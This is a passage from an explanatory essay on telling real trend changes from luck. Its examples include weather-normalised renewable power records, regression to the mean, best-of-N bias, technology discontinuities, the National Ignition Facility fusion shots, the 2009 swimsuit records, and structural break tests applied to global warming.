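A more ambitious method estimates how much electricity today's equipment would have produced in the weather of past years. The analyst takes hourly wind, sunshine and temperature data for, say, the past 40 years at the sites of current wind farms and solar panels, and uses a model to convert each hour's weather into electricity output. This gives 40 possible annual outputs for the same fleet. Their average is the normalised output, and their spread shows how much weather alone can change a year's output.

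Britain's average solar capacity in 2025 would have produced 20.1 TWh in that year's conditions and 16.7 TWh in those of 2024, a difference of 3.4 TWh with no change in equipment. With 40 years of weather data instead of two, an analyst could say whether a record exceeded what the same fleet would produce in, for example, 38 of those years.

This method also captures how different kinds of weather occur together. A cold, still evening raises demand and cuts wind output, and separate averages for each would miss the combination. The Royal Meteorological Society's *State of the Climate Report for the UK Energy Sector 2024-25*, which tracks wind output alongside weather-dependent demand, describes two such days in January 2025. On one, very low winds and cold pushed electricity prices to more than seven times the winter average. However, the method depends on a model that must represent the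 turbines, their locations and their maintenance roughly correctly.

Air pollution researchers do something similar with machine learning. They train a model to predict pollution from the weather, the date and the hour, then run it many times with weather drawn at random from past years. The average of the predictions shows how pollution would have changed in typical weather. The model can learn complicated patterns, such as still air trapping traffic fumes on cold mornings, but when emissions and weather change at the same time, its estimates may not separate their effects correctly.

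### Did wind and solar really pass fossil fuels?

A milestone needs a stricter test than a record, because a small swing can decide whether a year reaches it. Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reported that wind and solar together produced more electricity than fossil fuels in the EU for the first time in 2025. GreentechLead's *EU Wind and Solar Overtake Fossil Fuels in 2025* gives Ember's totals as 841 TWh (30.1%) for wind and solar and 809 TWh (29.0%) for fossil fuels.

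Wind and solar led fossil generation by 32 TWh. When they produce less, fossil plants usually fill much of the gap. If fossil plants fill all of it, each lost terawatt-hour narrows the lead by two. A shortfall of 16 TWh, less than 2% of wind and solar output, would then have erased the lead. By DNV's ratio for Britain, winds about 2% weaker would have been enough, and ordinary weather varies by more than that.

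The weather in 2025 probably delayed the crossing rather than hastened it, at least compared with 2024, which may not have been an average year itself. Early 2025 was sunnier than early 2024 but less windy and rainy. Wind output fell by 2% and hydropower by 12%, and Ember attributes most of an 8% rise in gas generation to the lack of hydropower. RenewEconomy puts that rise at 34 TWh, slightly more than the whole lead. The sunshine helped solar, which grew by 20%, but solar had grown by more than 20% in each of the three previous years.

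The speed of the trend matters more than the size of the lead. In 2020 fossil fuels were 17 percentage points ahead. By 2025 they were 1.1 points behind, a change of 3.6 points a year. The 1.1-point lead was equal to about four months of change at that rate. Bad weather could have moved the milestone to 2026, but only weather far outside the usual range could have delayed it by several years.

Wind and solar also overtook fossil fuels in Germany in the same year, by an equally thin margin. *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time* (Nam and Gabbatiss, 2026) puts wind and solar at 225 TWh and fossil fuels at 217 TWh. On the same assumption, a loss of 4 TWh, again under 2%, would have closed the gap. The evidence of unfavourable wind is stronger for Germany. The German Environment Agency's *Renewable electricity generation with limited growth* reports that wind output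 fell by about 2% to 136 TWh after historically weak winds in the first half of the year, although capacity at the end of the year was 6% higher.

Average capacity over the year rose by about 5%, so at 2024's load factor German turbines would have produced nearly 10 TWh more. Germany would then have missed the milestone only if solar output had been about 14 TWh, or 16%, lower. Britain's exceptional sunshine raised solar output there by only about 13% above normal, on the rough estimate above. Unless 2024 was unusually windy, Germany would probably have reached the milestone in ordinary weather.

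Data from the first half of 2026 support that judgement. Fraunhofer ISE's *Solar Power on the Rise Across Europe* reported 110.6 TWh from wind and solar and 78.6 TWh from fossil fuels. These figures leave out power that factories generate for their own use, so they are not comparable with the annual totals. Measured the same way, wind and solar's lead over fossil fuels grew from about 25 TWh in the first half of 2025 to 32 TWh a year later, even though fossil generation rose by 6%.

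### India's fall in coal power

Weather sometimes helps set a record by reducing demand. India's coal-fired generation fell by 3% in 2025, only its second full-year fall in at least half a century, after one during the pandemic. *India power sector review 2025* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, attributes 44% of the fall in coal and gas power to record growth in clean power, 36% to lower demand for air conditioning in milder weather, and 20% to a longer slowdown in demand.

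These shares are measured against the 2019–2024 trend, so their meaning depends on how fast coal and gas power had been growing. Suppose it had been growing by 5% a year. A fall of 3% would then be 8 points below trend. Weather would account for 2.9 points, so in normal weather generation would have been almost flat. If the earlier growth had been 3%, weather would account for 2.2 points, and generation would still have fallen by 0.8% in normal weather. The same published split can therefore mean either that mild weather caused the fall or that it only deepened it. The choice of years also matters, because 2019–2024 includes both the pandemic slump and the recovery.

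Either way, the split supports a more cautious forecast than the headline does. New solar and wind farms will go on displacing coal, but the next hot summer will push up demand for air conditioning again. The case for a lasting change was clearer in China. Myllyvirta found in *Coal power drops in China and India for first time* that coal power there fell by 1.6% while electricity demand grew by 5%, so weak demand cannot explain the fall.

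### Where the adjustment goes wrong

All these methods need a definition of normal weather, but the climate is changing. The Met Office found that the winter half-years of 2016–2025 were 3% wetter than those of 1991–2020 but 13% wetter than those of 1961–1990. An analyst using the older baseline would treat a typical recent winter as exceptionally wet and adjust hydropower output down to correct for it. Similarly, if winters keep getting milder, correcting heating demand to the 1991–2020 average will adjust the figures upward year after year. The corrected figures are useful for judging whether homes have become more efficient, but they are likely to overestimate how much heating people will need next winter.

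A second difficulty is that metered output leaves out electricity that the weather made possible but nobody used. Grid operators often tell wind farms to reduce output when power lines are full, a practice called curtailment. According to SmartestEnergy's *Storms help GB wind generation hit new high* (2026), they curtailed 3.6 TWh of British wind power in the first quarter of 2026. Adding that to the record 29.3 TWh gives almost 33 TWh, above the range estimated earlier for an average quarter. So the winds were probably stronger than the metered output suggests, though the comparison is imperfect because the estimate also started from metered output. An analyst should add curtailed power back when judging the turbines, but not when judging how much fossil fuel they displaced.

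Load factors reflect breakdowns, repairs and prices as well as the weather. Britain's offshore wind load factor barely moved in 2025 because repairs to cables and connections offset weaker winds, so a steady load factor does not show that the wind was steady. For the same reason, rainfall is not always a reliable guide to hydropower output. In 2025 British hydropower output and rainfall both fell by about 6%, but in the first quarter of 2026 output fell by 4.5% even though rainfall had increased.

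The opposite error is to remove a real improvement along with the weather. Newer and larger turbines often achieve higher load factors. Suppose better turbines replace old ones and permanently lift a fleet's load factor from 25% to 30%, while its capacity stays the same. The EU's five-year rule would give 26% in the first year, then 27%, 28%, 29% and finally 30%, making an immediate improvement look gradual. One very windy year at 30% would also give 26%, so the normalised figure alone could not distinguish the two cases in the first year, but data on the new turbines and on wind speeds could.

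## How much should base rates discount one extreme result?

An analyst can use wind measurements to correct a wind farm's output for the weather, but has no such measurements of luck and can allow for it only by looking at how similar results have behaved in the past. How much to discount an extreme result depends on how much the true values in a group differ and how much noise each reading contains.

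### Regression to the mean

Suppose a manufacturer's battery designs average 100 on a performance scale. Their true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6, and a single test adds noise with a standard deviation of 8. If a new design scores 120, how good is the design likely to be?

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. True differences contribute 36 and noise contributes 64, for a total of 100, so only 36% of the variation in test scores reflects real differences between designs. The best estimate keeps the same share of the surprise:

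**estimate = prior mean + [true variance / (true variance + noise variance)] × (reading − prior mean)**

The prior mean, the value we would have expected before the test, is 100. The estimate is 100 + 0.36 × 20 = 107.2. If the manufacturer tests the design again, the second score will on average be 107.2, although the battery has not changed.

The fraction comes from minimising the error. Let the surprise be t + e, where t is the design's true distance from the average and e is noise. If we estimate t by taking a fraction b of the surprise, the error is t − b(t + e), or (1 − b)t − be. Since t and e are independent, the average squared error is

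(1 − b)² × true variance + b² × noise variance

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = true variance / (true variance + noise variance). In the example, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 4.8. If true values and noise both follow bell curves, the design still has about a 7% chance of being no better than average.

Repeating the test reduces the discount. The average of four tests has a noise variance of 64/4 = 16, so the fraction rises to 36/52, or 0.69. An average score of 120 over four tests would give an estimate of 113.8.

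The two variances are seldom known, but a manufacturer can estimate the fraction without them by testing many designs twice. The correlation between first and second scores equals the fraction. If the correlation is 0.9, designs with extreme first scores keep most of their advantage on the second test, but if it is 0.2, they lose most of it.

### When the true level moves

The formula so far assumes a fixed true value, but most technologies improve. The Kalman filter, which engineers developed around 1960 to track moving objects from noisy readings, extends the formula to a true value that changes between readings.

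Let q be the variance of the real change from one reading to the next, divided by the variance of the noise. If we measure every variance in units of the noise variance, the noise has a variance of 1. Let p be the variance of our uncertainty about the level just before a new reading. By the same formula as before, the fraction of the surprise to keep is

K = p / (p + 1)

The uncertainty left after the reading is also p / (p + 1), so it equals K. Real change then adds q before the next reading, which makes the new p equal to K + q. After enough readings K settles at a constant value, which must satisfy K = (K + q) / (K + q + 1), or K² + qK − q = 0. The solution is

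**K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2**

If q is 0.1, K is about 0.27, so each surprise should move the estimate by 27% of its size.

| q (real change relative to noise) | K (share of a surprise to keep) | Readings needed to absorb 90% of a lasting jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 |

For a growing series, the surprise is the gap between the reading and the trend's forecast. In the hypothetical monthly series at the start, the forecast for month 6 was 110 and the reading was 118. With K at 0.27, the estimated level becomes 112.2 and the forecast for month 7 becomes 114.2. The actual value for month 7 would be 112 if month 6 was an outlier and 120 if it was a level shift, so the forecast falls between the two and misses in both cases.

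Discounting every surprising result by the same fraction works well when the underlying level drifts in many small steps. If the level usually stays on its trend but occasionally jumps, the estimate will move too far in response to ordinary noise and take too long to catch up with a real jump.

Some series need almost no discount. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the falling costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the effects of surprises do not fade. A pure random walk observed without noise has an infinite q and a K of 1, so the best forecast starts from the latest value. When they tested their method on past data, it predicted the size of its forecast errors well. Industry-wide costs average over many factories and sales, which removes much of the noise present in a single laboratory result.

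### The best of several attempts

These formulas also assume that every reading is reported. If someone publishes only the best of N equal attempts, the upward bias depends on N, as it did for the fastest of twenty flights. If each result has a chance F(x) of falling below some value x, the chance that all N do is F(x)ᴺ. For ten attempts, this is one half when F(x) is 0.933, so on a bell curve the median best result is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The average best result is almost the same, at 1.54.

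The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0.56 standard deviations of noise for the best of two to 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. A reader who doesn't know whether a company made ten attempts or 100 could misjudge the bias by about one standard deviation. The same problem arises when AI developers choose which of several scores to publish.

If the battery's 120 was the best of ten tests of the same design, we should first subtract 12.3 (1.54 × 8), which leaves 107.7. The best of ten varies less than a single test, so the fraction to keep rises to about 0.62. The final estimate is about 105, compared with 107 if the 120 came from a single test.

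But suppose the manufacturer had tested ten different designs once each, and the best had scored 120. Its estimated true value would still be 107.2, because designs that score 120 have an average true value of 107.2 however many others are tested alongside them. The fraction already allows for the winner's luck, provided that the prior mean and variance describe the group the designs came from. The extra correction is for unreported repeat tests of the same design.

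### How often technologies jump

A forecaster also needs to know how often technologies make real jumps. AI Impacts counted them to find out how likely sudden progress in AI might be. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some from questions on Facebook and Quora or a bounty offered to readers, and others from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for historical data and assembled 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the performance of chess programs.

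The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a series stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether each was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

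*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that produced large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and the George Washington Bridge. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps. About 32% of the trends it examined had at least one large, robust jump, but only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These jumps accounted for 14% of total progress.

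Some very large jumps did not lead to lasting progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, but it failed after about a month, and a working replacement took eight years. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, and Grace estimates that nobody built a larger one for forty years.

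In other cases, the jump was the start of faster growth. In 1987, a new superconductor raised the highest temperature at which such materials work to a level 140 years ahead of the trend. The trend then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a real jump should raise the estimated growth rate as well as the level.

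The size of a jump depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, along a curve that steepens towards a vertical line.

The most serious objection is that people suggested these technologies because their progress looked abrupt, so 32% must overstate how often an ordinary technology jumps. AI Impacts (2015) accepts this on the project's main page and calls its results a "loose upper bound".

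In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid favoring technologies that had jumped by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. Sempere judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had made big jumps. Sempere guessed that a third of these big jumps would pass a more thorough investigation, which would lower the share to 8%.

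A member of the earlier project replied that Sempere's 24% is the share of technologies that look like strong candidates, while the 32% is the share of candidates that survived investigation. Seven of Sempere's big jumps were also in the earlier project, and three of them had survived. Applying that rate to the 24% gives about 10%, close to Sempere's guess, though seven cases are very few. The rate for a single technology may be lower, because some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields with many chances for a big jump.

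Both figures are also the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, which can cover centuries. The chance that a particular new reading is a jump is much smaller.

### The fusion record that would not repeat

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. Its walls give off X-rays, which crush a capsule of fuel about two millimetres wide until the hydrogen atoms inside fuse. On 8 August 2021 a shot released about 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy, eight times the previous best of 0.17 MJ and about 70% of the energy in the laser beams. It was the 177th attempt since 2009, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore's latest attempts at ignition fall short* (2021).

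The best-of-N correction doesn't fit this case because the attempts were not equal: the laboratory had changed the design before the record. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) reports that the laboratory had narrowed the holes where the laser enters the cylinder, so that more energy reached the capsule. The capsule was also of better quality, and the tube that filled it with fuel was thinner.

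The team then tried to repeat the shot as exactly as possible. The first repeat gave 0.70 MJ and the second 0.43 MJ. Accounts of the later repeats differ. In *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* (Cartlidge, 2022), one senior scientist recalled three repeats in total and another recalled four. The laboratory's statement, *Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment* (2022), gives a range of 0.43 to 0.70 MJ. But the physicist Laurent Divol reported four repeats, ranging from 0.25 to 0.70 MJ, in the conference abstract *Dynamics and variability in near unity gain inertial confinement fusion implosions*.

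On Divol's figures, no repeat reached much more than half of the record, but even the worst beat the previous best. The geometric midpoint of the repeats' range is about 0.42 MJ, which is 2.5 times the old best, compared with eight times for the record. On a logarithmic scale, that midpoint retains about 43% of the record's gain. This figure is rough because the old best was itself the highest of many shots, but it shows both regression to the mean and a real improvement.

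The variation had identifiable causes. Tiny pits and voids in the diamond capsule let carbon mix into the fuel, where it radiated heat away. Imperfectly round capsules and slight differences in power between the beams made the implosion uneven. When Divol put the measured flaws into a computer model, it reproduced the differences in yield. The apparent luck was therefore partly a manufacturing problem that engineers could work on.

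Small flaws mattered so much because the shots were close to ignition, the point at which fusion heats the fuel faster than it cools. Just below that point, slightly less heating reduces fusion, which reduces heating further. Kruse's simulations in *Yield variability and robustness of a hydrodynamically scaled-up N210808* suggested that scaling up the design would first increase the variation in yield, then reduce it once the fuel burned reliably. Because the variation in such a system changes with the typical yield, a discount estimated from earlier, weaker shots would have been wrong.

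By September 2022 some critics saw the failed repeats as proof that the facility was unsuited to fusion energy. Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester was more hopeful, telling Cartlidge that within two to five years it could produce more energy than the laser delivered. It did so less than three months later, on 5 December 2022, when a shot with a thicker capsule and more laser energy produced 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light. The shot still used more electrical energy than it produced in fusion energy, because less than 1% of the electrical energy the laser draws reaches the target as light.

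The table combines yields from *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* (Physics Today), *Igniting the future* (IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Records are in bold.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion yield (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | **1.35** |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | **3.15** |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | **3.88** |
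| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | **5.2** |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | **8.6** |
| June 2025 | – | 2.4 |
| October 2025 | – | 3.6 |

A lower yield followed each of the last three records, but yields rose strongly over the whole period. The list overstates the facility's reliability because, from December 2022, it includes only shots that passed the break-even point.

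Two shots repeated earlier ones with nearly the same design. The July 2023 shot repeated that of December 2022 with a better capsule and produced 23% more energy. The April 2025 shot repeated that of February and produced 72% more, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes to a better target and better delivery of the laser energy. With only two results for the 2025 design, their geometric mean of about 6.6 MJ would be a more cautious forecast for a third attempt than April's 8.6 MJ.

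The lower yields later in 2025 are poor evidence that the April record was lucky, because those shots had other purposes. The June shot tested X-ray windows in the metal cylinder, and the October shot exposed plutonium samples to neutrons. Debris had also damaged the laser's optics, and Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the laser's energy was temporarily limited to 1.9 MJ. Comparing shots made under that limit with the record would require correcting for laser energy.

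The discount based on the repeats was right for predicting the yield of another shot of the 2021 design, but it was a poor guide to the best yield over the next four years, because that depended on how much the designers could still improve the design.

### Swimsuits that really were faster

In swimming, a new kind of suit led to fast times that swimmers could repeat until the rules changed. Speedo introduced a racing suit with polyurethane panels in 2008, and by 2009 rival companies were selling suits made entirely of such materials. The suits compressed the body, reduced drag and helped swimmers float. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, swimmers set 43 world records in eight days. Germany's Paul Biedermann swam the 200 metres freestyle in 1 minute 42.00 seconds, almost a second faster than Michael Phelps's record from the Beijing Olympics.

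Luck cannot explain so many records in one week. Swimmers' times vary little from race to race, so correcting for regression to the mean would have left most of the improvement. The result would have been a correct estimate of how fast these athletes were in these suits.

It would have failed as a forecast for 2010. In the summer of 2009, the sport's governing body voted to ban non-textile suits from January 2010, and men's suits could then reach no higher than the waist. Nobody set a world record in a 50-metre pool in 2010. The next came in July 2011, when Ryan Lochte won the 200 metres individual medley. At the same championships, Biedermann swam the 200 metres freestyle in 1 minute 44.88 seconds, nearly three seconds slower than in Rome.

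More races in 2009 would only have confirmed the new level. As with the Chinese solar tariff, the information that mattered was in the rules. The ban also made the record list a misleading measure of progress. Swimmers in textile suits could improve for years without breaking Biedermann's 400 metres record from Rome, which lasted until April 2025.

### Choosing a reference class

A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. A result usually belongs to several classes, which can have very different base rates. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features that are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, and in none of six trends that measured how well products did their main job. A new product that is both unusually large and unusually effective could belong to either group. The second group is also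 small. If 39% of all such trends had large jumps, a sample of six would still contain none about one time in twenty.

A calculation shows how much this choice can matter. In the monthly series, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 and month 6 was 8 above trend. Suppose lasting jumps are rare and their sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A reading 8 above trend is then 7.5 times as likely after a jump as from noise alone, so we multiply the prior odds of a jump by 7.5 to get the new odds. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three base rates.

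| Share of readings that are jumps | One reading 8 above trend | One reading 12 above trend | Two in a row, each 8 above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 82% | 65% |
| 5% | 28% | 96% | 91% |
| 20% | 65% | 99% | 98% |

When a single reading is 8 above trend, the base rate determines whether a lasting jump is unlikely or probable. It matters much less when the reading is 12 above, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. If extreme errors are more common than that, 12 is weaker evidence than the table indicates. The rates from the study of past technologies don't apply directly here, because they count jumps worth a century of progress, and 8 is only four months of growth in this series.

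Choosing a reference class is easier once the question is precise. In August 2021, a forecaster predicting the next identical shot could have compared the fusion record with earlier lucky results that did not repeat. Past jumps that began a period of faster growth were better suited to forecasting the best yield by 2025. Critics and supporters of the facility could each find a class that fitted their view, so it is better to choose the classes before working out what each implies.

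There is also a trade-off between how similar the cases are and how many there are. Earlier repeats of one fusion design closely resemble the next repeat, but there were only a few of them. A list of 50 technologies provides more cases, most of which have little in common with a laser. If several classes seem reasonable, a forecaster can take a weighted average of their base rates. With equal weights, the three rates in the table average 8.7%, and one reading 8 above trend raises this to 42%.

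Averaging the three final probabilities would give 33%, which is too low. The surprising reading is evidence that the series belongs to a class in which jumps are common, and averaging the base rates first, which gives 42%, takes this into account. The range, 7% to 65%, is also worth reporting, because 42% alone would hide how much depends on the choice of class.

A second reading does more to show whether the change is lasting than further argument about reference classes, as the last column of the table shows. But the calculation considers only noise and lasting jumps, so a swimsuit or a subsidy that lasted two months would pass the same test.

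## How do structural break tests tell a bend in the trend from a run of luck?

Once several readings have followed a record, an analyst can check whether the trend has changed. A structural break test compares how well a series is fitted by a single straight line and by a line whose level or slope changes at some date. The second line always fits at least as well, even when the trend hasn't changed, because its extra parameters can fit noise. The test therefore checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than luck alone would usually produce.

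### One line or two?

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic version in 1960, for a date chosen in advance. Suppose a factory bought new machines at the start of year 6, and its output over ten years was as follows:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 33 |

The analyst first fits one line to all ten years by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. This line rises by 2.6 a year, and its squared errors add up to 11.15. The analyst then fits separate lines to years 1–5 and years 6–10. These rise by 1.9 and 3.1 a year, and their squared errors add up to 3.80.

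The F statistic compares this improvement with the noise that remains:

**F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]**

S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two, and n is the number of readings. The second line adds two coefficients, an intercept and a slope, so the formula divides the improvement by 2. Two lines use four coefficients in all, which leaves n − 4 readings' worth of information about the noise. For the factory, F is (7.35 / 2) / (3.80 / 6), or 5.8.

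If the trend never changed, and the noise is independent from year to year and follows a bell curve, F will exceed 5.14 5% of the time. It will reach 5.8 about 4% of the time, so the analyst can reject the single line at the usual 5% level. The result doesn't show whether the level or the slope changed, or whether the machines were responsible.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

Now suppose nobody had a date in mind. The analyst could try every date that leaves at least three years on each side:

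| First year of the second line | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Year 8 gives the largest F because output jumped from 23 to 28. If the analyst had chosen year 8 in advance, an F of 8.1 or more would occur by chance only 2% of the time. But the analyst picked year 8 because its F was large. In a series with no break, the largest of five F values will exceed 5.14 more often than any single one does. The chance that it does so could be as high as 25%, although it is lower in practice because neighbouring dates share most of their data.

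A simple and cautious remedy is to require a 1% result at each of the five dates, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. This raises the critical value from 5.14 to 10.9, so an F of 8.1 falls short. The probability of getting an F that high by chance at one or more of the five dates is between 2% and 10%. An F of 5.8 at a date named in advance may therefore be better evidence than an F of 8.1 found by searching.

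In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F over all possible break dates. According to the software company EViews, Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how that maximum behaves when there is no break. The Quandt–Andrews test compares the largest F with the values that such a search would produce by luck. In the lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends searching only the middle 70% of the series, since a line fitted to a few readings at either end is unreliable.

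The correction is large. For a change in one coefficient, the 1% critical value of a closely related statistic is 6.6 when the break date is known and 12.2 when it has to be searched for. Even the corrected test can be too lenient in a short series. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of American economic growth from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's formula gave a 0.8% chance of a result at least as strong as his if there was no break. When Hansen instead simulated series of the same length without a break, the chance was 10.6%.

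Even a famous date may have been chosen after seeing the data. Economists have often tested for a break at the 1970s oil shock, but they remember it as a turning point partly because growth slowed afterwards.

### More than one break

A long series may have changed several times. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to any number of breaks. One of their approaches compares all combinations of break dates. Three breaks can be placed in 174 annual readings in almost 850,000 ways, but a computer doesn't need to fit each combination separately. The squared error of a segment depends only on where it starts and ends, and there are just 15,225 possible segments. The computer can fit each segment once, then find the best combination by building up from shorter stretches of the series.

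The other approach is sequential. The analyst finds the strongest single break, splits the series there and tests each part for another, repeating this until no part shows one. The analyst then has to re-estimate the first break's date, because a second break that had not yet been found may have affected the original estimate.

Adding breaks always reduces the squared error, so the analyst also needs a rule for stopping. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each extra parameter:

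**BIC = n × ln(S / n) + p × ln n**

S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters, including the break dates. The analyst chooses the number of breaks that gives the lowest BIC. With 174 readings, each parameter adds 5.2 to the BIC, so a break that adds four parameters must improve the fit by more than 20.6 to lower the BIC overall.

BIC works best in long series. In the ten-year factory example, using it would mean accepting any break with an F statistic above about 3.0. Luck alone would produce an F that high 13% of the time, even at a date chosen in advance.

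### Watching as the data arrive

The tests described so far look back over a finished series. Someone following a technology month by month can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for factory quality control. Each month, the analyst divides the gap between the reading and the old trend by the standard deviation of the noise, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. If it passes a threshold, usually 4 or 5, the analyst investigates.

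In the hypothetical monthly series from earlier, month 6 was 8 above trend and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. That month adds 8/3 − 0.5, or 2.2, to the total. The next steps depend on what kind of event it was, ignoring any further noise:

| Total after | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Level shift | 2.2 | 4.3 | **6.5** |
| Slope change | 2.2 | **7.0** | **14.5** |

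With a threshold of 5, a slope change raises the alarm in month 7 and a level shift in month 8, while an outlier never does. If the noise is independent and the old trend is known, false alarms occur about once every 930 readings. Lowering the threshold to 3 would detect the level shift a month earlier, but false alarms would occur about once every 120 readings.

### Has global warming sped up?

The global temperature record has prompted a long argument about these tests. In the early 2000s, some people claimed that warming had paused, but break tests found no significant slowdown. After 2023 became the hottest year on record, the argument turned to whether warming had accelerated.

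Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues analysed four datasets of annual temperatures in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024). Three of the datasets run from 1850 to 2023, and the other starts in 1880. They fitted lines that could bend at any date and used BIC to choose the number of bends. In every dataset they found one bend, between 1967 and 1973, and none later.

They then looked at the years since 1970 in HadCRUT, a British dataset. The best candidate for a second bend was 2012. The warming rate rose from 0.19°C per decade before 2012 to 0.29°C per decade afterward, an increase of 53%. To judge whether this could be luck, they simulated 100,000 series with a constant warming rate and similar noise, searched each for its best bend, and recorded the largest t statistic (the change in slope divided by its standard error). In 95% of the simulations it stayed below 3.11.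 The t statistic for the real series was 1.53, below both that threshold and the 2.01 that would apply if the date had been known in advance.

The temperature in 2023 was far above trend, in the top 1% of the distribution that Beaulieu and colleagues forecast from data up to 2022. A record can therefore be very unlikely under the old trend without showing that the slope has changed. Beaulieu told AGCanada that recent records were "not necessarily inconsistent with steadily increasing global warming".

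### Few readings after the change

The test's failure to detect a surge in warming was weak evidence that none had occurred. With only 11 years of data after 2012, the warming rate would have had to rise by 107%, to 0.39°C a decade, for the test to detect the change. The test would probably have missed a real increase of 50% or even 80%.

A slope fitted to a short stretch of data is very uncertain. If the noise is independent from year to year and has a standard deviation of 0.097°C, as in HadCRUT, a separate line through 11 yearly readings has a standard error of 0.09°C a decade, about half the old warming rate. With 22 readings, the standard error falls to 0.03°C a decade. Doubling the length of the stretch makes the slope almost three times as precise, because there are more readings and they span a longer period. Requiring the two lines to meet, as Beaulieu and colleagues did, makes the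 slope more precise still.

They calculated how large an increase the test could detect by a given year:

| Surge begins | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

For a surge beginning in 2015 to be detectable by 2024, the rate of warming would have had to rise by 133%. Break tests are therefore weakest soon after a possible change, when a forecaster most wants to use them. A smaller increase would have been enough if satellites or a physical model had supplied the date independently, because the test would not have had to correct for searching for the date.

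### Removing known causes of noise

The other way to gain power is to reduce the noise. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf used five temperature datasets up to 2024 and first subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, much as an energy analyst corrects electricity output for the weather. They estimated these effects by relating temperature to measurements of each factor, allowing for a delay of some months.

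In the adjusted data, a bend in 2013 or 2014 passed the test with over 99% confidence in all five datasets. A second test, which fitted a smooth quadratic curve instead of a bend, showed acceleration with over 98% confidence. Without the adjustment, neither test reached 95% confidence, even with 2024 included. When Foster and Rahmstorf kept the adjustment but left out 2023 and 2024, the two hottest years, only two of the five datasets reached 95%. The disagreement with Beaulieu and colleagues therefore came mainly from the adjustment, though including those two years strengthened the result. Foster told Carbon Brief that scientists already agreed the rate was higher than before, but "we couldn't prove that statistically".

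The adjustment adds its own uncertainty. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considered the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. If the correction left some of El Niño's warming in 2023 and 2024, the series would end too high and appear to accelerate. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge this possibility, but point out that their correction lowered 2024's temperature considerably and 2023's slightly, making those years less extreme.

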